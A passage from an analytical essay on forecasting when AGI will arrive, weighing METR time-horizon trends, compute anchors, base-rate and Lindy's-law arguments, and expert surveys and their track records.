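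The estimated speed of the trend depends on the start date. In Time Horizon 1.1, released in January, METR (2026) found that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89.

Later results allow a rough test of these rates. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Starting from that figure, the three rates predict 14, 24 and 48 hours for a leading model released on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update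 found that models including Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 89-day rate came closest, even though it covered the shortest period and so looked the least reliable. The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

The table extends each rate from 40 hours in September 2026 to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

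| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months | May 2028 |
| 131 days | September 2028 |
| 196 days | September 2029 |

Nobody knows what horizon AGI would need, but if horizons double every 3.6 months, requiring one ten times as long pushes the forecast back by only a year.

### The ceiling of METR's test

Until November, METR couldn't measure the best models properly. Only 31 of its tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those. None took more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

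Near such a ceiling, better results can lower the estimate from the fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 to show it passing every task of under 15 minutes, which it had not actually done. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours.

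These errors change forecast dates less than they seem to. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the forecast date moves later by only one doubling time, or about three and a half months.

A bigger problem is that the tasks may not represent the rest of human work. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, visual computer use would reach any given horizon about two years after software does.

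The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score all of them and that none involves working with other agents. He also thinks METR's sample of people was biased and too small. Naam points out that at 80% reliability, the horizon for OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

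METR's November update tried to include messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is therefore better evidence about when AI will do long, checkable tasks than about when AGI will arrive.

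Extrapolating the trend also assumes that the method stays similar. All the well-known models on the trend, from GPT-2 to Astra, are language models. The trend continued when developers added human feedback and then long chains of reasoning, and it sped up after 2024. This is good evidence that the trend can continue through changes like these, but it doesn't show whether the trend would continue without the transformer or gradient descent. A future slowdown would also be hard to predict, because a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first.

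### Comparing a training run with a brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI without knowing how it would work. Cold Takes, a blog that summarised her report, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. That date depends on the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and how much companies will spend.

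The first estimate is harder. Epoch AI explains that Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept". If some amount of computation produced general intelligence in people, a similar amount might produce it in a machine. But it isn't obvious what counts as training a brain, so she used six comparisons, or anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts what one brain does from birth to age 32, which is about a billion seconds. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is

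10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that much computation, and the model was not transformative. This doesn't refute Cotra, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. With her adjustments, the median requirement in 2020 was about 10²⁸ operations. She expected it to halve every three and a half years, which would make it about 3 × 10²⁷ now. A company that used 10²⁶ operations today and quadrupled that every year would reach this level in about two and a half years. However, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, and most of her other anchors require more computation.

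The largest anchor counts all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Cotra's median estimate is about 10⁴¹ operations, and she gives this anchor a 10% weight, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. She assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's. The total excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which repeating evolution would also require. Some people still treat it as an upper limit because they are sure that repeating evolution would work.

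These anchors don't require AGI to be a language model, or even a neural network, but they assume that somebody will have a suitable algorithm by about the time the computation becomes affordable. That has been a reasonable guess for deep learning, where more computation made old ideas work, but it is much weaker if AGI needs a new idea. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would need only 2 × 10²² operations, companies have had enough hardware for years, and the date depends entirely on when somebody finds the algorithm.

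### Starting from decades without success

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 what we should believe if we knew only how long people had tried to build AGI without succeeding. He treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each year without success is slight evidence that the chance is low.

Suppose that before the first trial we would have given it a 1 in N chance. After n failures, the chance of success within the next s trials is

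s / (N − 1 + n + s)

Davidson's central choice for N was 300, based on how often researchers achieve comparably ambitious goals, such as proving famous conjectures. After about 70 years without success, the chance of AGI within nine more years is 9/(299 + 70 + 9), or 2.4%. It would be 5% if N were 100, and 11% if N were 2, as in Laplace's rule of succession.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. There are many more AI researchers now, so a year of research involves far more work than a year in the 1960s did. Suppose the next nine years will contain as much work as the past 70. If we keep the same N but count units of work instead of years, the chance becomes 70/(299 + 70 + 70), or 16%. Davidson also counted research effort and computation in this way, and his overall estimate was about 8% by 2036.

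This approach assumes nothing about the method, so a change of paradigm can't invalidate it. But it also ignores everything we know about current systems, so it would give the same answer if the best AI of 2026 could barely play draughts. Davidson meant it as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and that evidence should now count for much more than the starting point.

### Counting missing insights

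The Median Group, a small research organisation, uses a count of important ideas in AI to estimate how fast researchers have found them. Its model combines that rate with a guess about what share of the ideas needed for AGI is already known. If researchers took 70 years to find 80% of the ideas and keep the same pace, the rest will take 17.5 years. If they found 90% in that time, the rest will take about 8 years, and if they found half, another 70.

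Nearly everything depends on that share, and nobody knows how to measure it. We could instead guess the number of ideas still missing. Demis Hassabis thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that one or two big ones are. Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. That is one every 12 years or so overall, but one every four years since 2010. If such ideas arrive at random at a steady rate, these are the chances of finding the missing ones within nine years:

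| Rate of discovery | One idea missing | Two ideas missing |
|---|---|---|
| Six in 70 years | 54% | 18% |
| Four in 16 years | 89% | 66% |

Both rows are probably too optimistic because they assume that every new landmark is one of the missing ideas. People also choose landmarks in hindsight, and recent advances may look larger now than they will in 2050.

Forecasting by counting insights can accommodate a change of paradigm, because a replacement for gradient descent would be one of the insights counted. But this method assumes that insights of very different sizes are comparable, and that the next one will be about as hard to find as the last.

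### Asking people

Surveys and prediction markets can, in principle, take all of this into account. A respondent might consider METR's trend, the missing ideas and factors that no formula includes. But the answer combines a belief about whether current methods will be enough with a belief about how long a replacement would take, so two people who both answer 2040 may disagree completely about how AGI will arrive.

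Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings can move the forecast date of AGI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition is the same. They add that the field lacks resolved forecasts, so nobody can check which forecasters are well calibrated about AGI. Experts with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Surveys, markets and computing models have all shifted towards earlier dates, but these methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they treat the shared shift as a stronger signal. Many respondents have seen METR's graph, and many forecasters have read Cotra's report, so an error in either could affect several methods at once.

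A survey could ask separately whether current methods will suffice for AGI, when AGI will arrive if they do, and when it will arrive if they don't. Sarma and colleagues already recommend conditional questions about investment and strategy, and conditional questions about paradigms could work too.

### The Lindy argument

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered a simple way to answer the last of those questions in May 2026. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If a paradigm has lasted t years, the chance that something will supersede it within s more years is

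s / (t + s)

Astral Codex Ten gives only the resulting dates, but this formula produces them. The formula follows from assuming that we are looking at the paradigm at a random point in its life. Suppose the paradigm has lasted nine years. For it to end within three more, those nine years must be at least 9/12 of its total life. If every fraction is equally likely, the chance of that is 25%.

The transformer dates from 2017, so the median estimate for its successor is nine years away, in 2035, with a 25% chance of one by 2029. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of 16 more years until a successor and a 25% chance of one within about five years. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

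The same formula also has a long upper tail, which he mentions but doesn't quantify. It gives the transformer a 25% chance of lasting at least 27 more years, to 2053, and deep learning a 25% chance of lasting at least 48 more, to 2074. Quoting only the early quarter makes the method sound more favourable to short timelines than it is.

When N is 1, Davidson's formula reduces to Lindy's law. After n failures, the chance of success within s further trials is then s/(n + s). With his larger N, we should expect a hard goal to take a long time even before anyone has failed at it. Alexander can reasonably leave out this assumption, because researchers have replaced AI paradigms several times, whereas nobody has yet built AGI.

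### Changing the start date

The formula needs a start date, and the choice of date depends on what we think a successor has to replace.

| What a successor replaces | Start | Median date | Chance within nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without long reasoning | 2024 | 2028 | 82% |
| The transformer, counted from its dominance | 2020 | 2032 | 60% |
| The transformer, counted from its invention | 2017 | 2035 | 50% |
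| Deep learning, counted from AlexNet | 2012 | 2040 | 39% |
| Deep learning, by Alexander's date | 2010 | 2042 | 36% |
| Neural networks | 1957 | 2095 | 12% |

Changing the transformer's start date by three years changes the chance by ten percentage points. Using neural networks in general instead of the transformer cuts it by more than three-quarters. So we can't put a Lindy date on "AGI needs a new paradigm" until somebody specifies which level has to change. The top row shows how easy it is to get a high number, since we can always find something recent and call it a paradigm.

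The median forecast also moves two years later for each year the transformer keeps its lead. If it still leads in 2027, it will have lasted ten years and the median will be 2037.

### Does Lindy's law apply here?

Lindy's law is meant for cases where we know only something's age, but we know more than that about the transformer. Its rivals so far mostly match it rather than beat it, and existing chips, software and skills suit it, which are reasons to expect it to last longer than the formula implies. On the other hand, companies have recently put billions of dollars into alternatives.

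We also may not be asking at a random time. People discuss replacing a paradigm most when it seems to be struggling or a rival has just appeared, which would make an early end more likely than the formula implies. But they also discussed it in 2025, when pretraining progress had slowed, and the transformer survived.

Growth in research makes the largest difference. If research effort doubled every three years, the next nine years would contain eight times as much work as the past nine. Counting effort instead of years would raise the chance of a successor from 50% to 89%. But researchers also find the easy ideas first, and Alexander argues that the two effects usually cancel, so advances arrive at a roughly constant rate. He expects AI researchers to speed up advances and therefore calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

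There is now some evidence about that acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If the search for paradigms sped up as much, nine years would hold 17 years of research at the old pace, and the chance of a successor would be 17/(9 + 17), or 65%. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. The estimate also concerns improvement on tasks that are easy to check, and finding a new learning method is a different kind of work, so calling 65% an "upper bound" seems too strong.

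Finally, a successor to the transformer may not lead to AGI. Hybrids that mix attention with recurrent layers could replace it but save only a modest amount of computation. Lindy's law at best predicts when a change of a certain size will happen, so forecasters must separately estimate the chance that the change would lead to AGI.

### Would scaling resume where language models stop?

Alexander also argues that forecasters can extend the trend in language models even if language models never reach AGI. He writes that new paradigms have let scaling continue after old ones stopped turning extra computation into results efficiently. If language models stall, he expects one of the existing proposals to restart progress within months, from the same point and at the same rate.

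Recent history partly supports this. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning, which could start from existing language models, kept the company's models improving. World models or a better memory could plausibly be added in the same way.

A replacement for gradient descent would face more difficulty, because it might not be able to use an existing model's weights and would then have to relearn what they contain. Some earlier changes of method involved long gaps. For example, neural networks were out of favour for more than a decade before AlexNet. Many researchers had proposals then too, but nobody could make them work.

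This claim also fits poorly with Lindy's law. If the successor is already among the companies' proposals, they need only a few months to find it. If it hasn't been discovered yet, the formula gives a 50% chance that the wait will exceed nine years. Progress would continue without a gap only if the discovery came before the wall or if existing proposals were enough.

### Combining the routes

A forecaster who is unsure which method will lead to AGI can estimate the chance of each route separately and add the results. The calculation below uses illustrative numbers to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2035.

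Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods, with incremental changes, are enough for AGI, and a 60% chance that, if they are, they produce it by the end of 2035. This route then contributes 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points, to the total probability of AGI by that date.

If current methods aren't enough, somebody has to discover a successor and then spend three years scaling it up. That means the discovery has to come by the end of 2032, about six years from now. Under Lindy's law, with the transformer's nine years as t, the chance of that is 6/(9 + 6), or 40%. If the successor has a 50% chance of being enough for AGI, this route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, bringing the total to 40%.

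The table raises and lowers each input by 25 percentage points while the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Total if 25 points lower | Total if 25 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| AGI by the end of 2035, if they are | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| Somebody finds a successor in time | 40% | 34% | 46% |
| The successor is enough | 50% | 35% | 45% |

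The total depends most on the speed of current methods, and almost as much on whether they are enough for AGI. The details of Lindy's law matter much less. Dating the paradigm from AlexNet instead of the transformer lowers the total only to 37.5%. The total would be 42.5% if scaling took no time and about 36% if it took six years.

Someone certain that current methods will fail would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, all of it from the successor. That is half the original estimate but still too high to ignore. Someone certain that current methods are enough would say 60%. Complete disagreement about the paradigm therefore changes the estimate by 40 percentage points. Two people who agree about the paradigm could differ by more than that if they expect current methods to improve at different rates.

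The calculation leaves out a case in which current methods might be enough eventually but not by 2035, and a successor could get there first. If the chances are independent, this adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points. They probably aren't, though. Strong language models would help researchers look for a successor, while a stall would give companies more reason to look but might reduce the money available.

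### Can anyone forecast past a paradigm shift?

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind are sceptical about this kind of calculation, and write that predicting the changes due to "true" paradigm shifts, and their impacts, "is near impossible". They are discussing progress from AGI to superintelligence, but the reason also applies before AGI. A fitted trend describes methods that people have already used, and a completely new method could need different amounts of data, energy and computation. Of the routes they consider, they think only continued scaling lets forecasters fit models to historical data.

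If they are right, the 40% chance of finding a successor in time is little more than a guess, and so is the 50% chance that it would be enough. Lindy's law doesn't help with this, because it uses only the age of the old method. We could instead decline to estimate the successor's contribution. In the example, current methods would still contribute 30 percentage points and the successor could add between 0 and 50, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 would be between 30% and 80%.

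That range is wide, but anyone who accepts the estimates for current methods can still rule out claims that AGI by 2035 is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Genewein and colleagues suggest accounting for paradigm shifts by studying the limits of intelligence in ways that don't depend on a particular method. Forecasters won't need Lindy's law if the missing piece turns out to be something many researchers are already pursuing, such as continual learning.

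## What dates and probabilities do forecasters give?

Most published forecasts of AGI give a date without specifying which method will achieve it. A few surveys have asked researchers whether current methods are enough, and the heads of AI laboratories have said what they think is missing. But someone who thinks AGI needs something new may still expect deep learning to remain the main method.

### The AAAI survey

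The most quoted figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US-based scientific society. The AAAI surveyed its community and published the results in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part, about a fifth of them students. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and 53% came from North America. The 76% probably doesn't describe all 475, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (the study of systems with physical bodies). If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents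 roughly 110 to 200 people. Those who chose to answer questions on AGI may also hold stronger views on it than those who didn't.

Journalists often changed the wording. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76% to all 475 researchers and to large language models instead of current approaches. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also put language models in its headline. Narrowing the claim to language models does little harm, because anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches would produce AGI must also doubt that scaling one of them would. "Dead end" is a worse distortion, since a method can be insufficient by itself and still supply most of what AGI needs.

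The result does not show that respondents expect something to displace deep learning. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" while expecting either that transformers will reach AGI once somebody adds continual learning or that the field will return to symbolic programs. The question also had no date. Deep learning could fall short of AGI for decades and still be the best method available.

The 76% is also a share of respondents, not a probability that scaling will fail. If each of them gave scaling a 30% chance of success and each of the other 24% gave it 80%, the average would be 0.76 × 30% + 0.24 × 80%, or 42%. If the two groups instead gave 10% and 60%, the average would be 22%. The survey result would be 76% in both cases.

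The answers are also dated, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and "current approaches" covered less than it does now. In the section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. Four months after the report appeared, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with solutions written in ordinary prose. Contest mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but symbolic methods should matter most there, so this result is a reason to give less weight to the panel's views on which methods are necessary.

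### A smaller survey from October 2026

The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough.

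With so few respondents, the margin of error on the 52.4% is about ten percentage points even if the sample was random, so the true figure may be below half. The survey also does not show that scepticism has fallen since the AAAI's 76%, because Cybernews asked different people a different question. Cybernews did not define "breakthrough" either, so some respondents may have been thinking of better memory for language models and others of a replacement for gradient descent.

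Of the 103 researchers surveyed, 23 thought that AGI already exists and 45 expected it within five years. The 54 who said it needs a fundamental breakthrough presumably came from the 80 who thought it was still to come. If so, at least 19 people, close to a fifth of the sample, thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and will arrive within five years, since 45 and 54 add up to 99, which is 19 more than 80.

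### What laboratory leaders think is missing

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Yet he also believes that AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). He sets a high standard for AGI, requiring every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to come up with an important conjecture as well as prove one. He must think there is a fair chance that current methods can meet this standard, or that researchers will find the missing ideas quickly.

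The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads DeepMind's work on Gemini, thinks models still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, though he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago.

LeCun argued in May 2026 that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means being able to solve new problems without training for them. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games weakened that argument, but not his objections about grounding and lasting memory. The successor to language models that he wants would still learn by gradient descent.

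Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known supporter of the opposite view, that scaling up methods much like today's will achieve most or all of the progress needed for AGI. He sees AI's abilities as improving continuously, with no clear line where AGI begins. In March 2025, Tom Barfield of the news agency AFP quoted him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026".

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would arrive within a couple of years, though its abilities would still be uneven (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, 2026). His percentage describes progress so far, not the probability that current methods will reach AGI. The remaining work could be routine engineering or could include the hardest idea. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes both OpenAI's chief executive, Sam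 Altman, and Elon Musk as saying that we are already in the singularity, a time when AI changes the world too fast for anyone to predict, but neither statement includes anything a forecaster could check.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI able to "autonomously build its own successor", according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). That successor could be another transformer, so his 60% isn't the probability that a new method will replace deep learning.

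Many academics distrust predictions from people with so much money at stake. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune (2025) that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". But LeCun also runs a company, and its success depends on language models falling short. Some academics have a stake too, because they work on the alternatives.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. This difference could be due to financial incentives, laboratory staff's access to unreleased models, or people who expect rapid progress being more likely to take jobs there.

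### The dates side by side

The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, which ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

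The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
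| AI Impacts, same survey | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, as most of the panel agrees | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
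| Cybernews, 103 researchers | A system as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |
| Hassabis | Every human cognitive ability | May 2026 | Possible within five years |
| Brockman | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | 2026 | Within a couple of years |
| Clark | An AI that could build its own successor | May 2026 | 60% by the end of 2028 |

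The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It could arrive well before AGI because it needs only one skill. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, moved its dates slightly earlier.

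The FRI's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that condition. On the same assumption, the panel's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
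|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That figure is halfway between the last two rows, which puts the date at around 2057. The date is approximate because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. Comparing the FRI's 2050 directly with AI Impacts' 2042 therefore understates the gap by about seven years.

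The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion. A system wouldn't count as AGI if most panellists said it wasn't, and the Cybernews respondents already disagree about whether AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier FRI question with a worse version of this problem. That question asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, but the FRI's report described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. An answer of 20% could have come from somebody who was certain that progress would be slow but expected a fifth of the panel to disagree, or from somebody who saw a 20% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would agree. The 2026 question avoids that ambiguity by asking for the probability of a definite event.

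### Why the dates are so far apart

Differences in definition, the usual explanation for differing forecasts, can't account for the gap between AI Impacts and the FRI. AI Impacts' definition is harder to meet in most respects. It includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the FRI excludes physical work and allows up to five times the cost of human labour. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave a date about 15 years earlier than the FRI experts' overall median. The FRI does require higher-quality work, at the level of a 90th-percentile professional, but that seems unlikely to outweigh AI Impacts' inclusion of physical work.

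Part of the gap may arise because AI Impacts told respondents to think about technical feasibility rather than adoption, while the FRI's system has to be on sale and widely recognised. In answer to another question, the FRI's experts gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match the rise of humans, the top level on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. That is only about half of their overall chance of AGI by 2039, which suggests that some of them expect AGI to exist for a while before it transforms the world.

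The samples differ too. The FRI's panel includes economists and policy researchers, while everyone in AI Impacts' sample had published at an AI venue. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues. If those people expect AGI sooner, AI Impacts' date is too late. But Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, because people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

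Selection bias is even stronger in surveys of AI safety specialists. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on its dangers and so rarely become leaders in AI safety.

Even within one panel, the spread is wide. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty account for roughly half of the variation each. To see what this means, suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2032 and another's on 2044, and each has a standard deviation of six years. The average is 2038, and each expert is six years away from it. Variance is the square of these distances, so the two sources are equal:

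total variance = within experts + between experts = 6² + 6² = 72

The square root of 72 is about 8.5, so anyone who combines the two forecasts should be less certain than either expert. Real disagreements can be large, as the experts' answers on mathematics show. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

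Disagreement about methods could explain much of this spread, but none of the surveys in the table had a question about which method respondents had in mind when they gave a date. A median can be misleading without that information. Suppose a respondent thinks there is an even chance that current methods are enough. If they are, she expects AGI between 2028 and 2036, and if they aren't, between 2045 and 2075. Her median could be any year from 2036 to 2045, because half of her probability lies on each side of that gap, even though she thinks AGI won't arrive in those years.

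### How good have the forecasts been?

AI Impacts has asked about machines that outperform people at every task four times since 2016.

| Year of survey | 50% date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that the first three rounds used nearly identical questions, so changes in wording probably don't explain the shift. The date for automating every occupation also moved, from 2116 to 2098 between the last two rounds. The answers to the two questions are now 56 years apart, and AI Impacts still can't fully explain the gap.

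If forecasters were using all the available evidence, their dates should be as likely to move later as earlier. All three changes were towards earlier dates, but this would happen by chance one time in eight, and different people answered each time, so it is only mild evidence that researchers had been too cautious. Extending the trend would be a mistake, because the forecast wait fell by 19 years between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, and at that rate it would reach zero in 2027 whatever happened in AI.

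Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already most of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

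Their next forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, the slowest rate METR has measured, that would take until early 2027. METR measured its rates for 50% horizons, so the comparison isn't exact, but progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' 2030 date to be right.

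*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting risks and technical progress. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on one important question. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%.

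One such surprise proves little, because things with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, and the tournament had 172 questions. But it is more worrying because the FRI's panel has erred in the same direction. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

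Benchmark results are also hard to predict because abilities can appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models improving sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The improvement came from using existing models differently and required no new kind of network.

By contrast, many early predictions about AGI itself have failed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. AAAI attributes the field's "winters", the periods when it fell out of favour, to promises of this kind. Gary Marcus said at the Royal Society in October 2025 that he had been hearing for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the problem next year. Amodei's forecast of "as early as 2026" is harder to score, because he said "could", which allows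 for later dates, and he doesn't recognise a clear threshold.

But this record can only show that predictions were too early. If AGI hasn't arrived, every predicted date that has passed was too early, and we can't yet show that any later date is too late. If most forecasters in 1990 had said 2100, we still couldn't tell whether they were too cautious. The benchmark forecasts could have missed in either direction, so they are better evidence of bias.

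Experts' errors in forecasting benchmark scores don't show how far to move a date for AGI. Experts have mostly predicted too little progress on tests that a computer can mark, which are also the tests that developers can train for. Somebody could expect models to do better on every such test and still be right that a model able to learn a job over several years is decades away. A sensible correction would move the surveys' dates earlier, but by less than the benchmark errors suggest. Predictions of AGI within two years warrant suspicion because similar predictions have been failing for sixty years.

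### Which forecasts include a new paradigm?

Hassabis is the only laboratory leader quoted here who gives a probability that ideas are missing, and his 50% isn't specifically about a change of paradigm. The AAAI and Cybernews surveys counted how many respondents held a view and didn't ask them for probabilities. Steven Byrnes gives a range of 5 to 25 years for brain-like AGI, which is only one possible successor to deep learning. Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate the chances of a successor to the transformer or to deep learning, based only on their ages.

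The forecasts with the most respondents, from AI Impacts and the FRI, don't specify which method would produce AGI. The FRI came closer when it asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but that question produced a list of obstacles rather than a probability.

The AI Futures Project makes a stronger assumption about method. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation an Automated Coder would need, and all the leading models on that trend are language models. The project's forecasting model can allow for faster improvement, but it gives no reason to expect a method whose abilities grow with computation in a completely different way.

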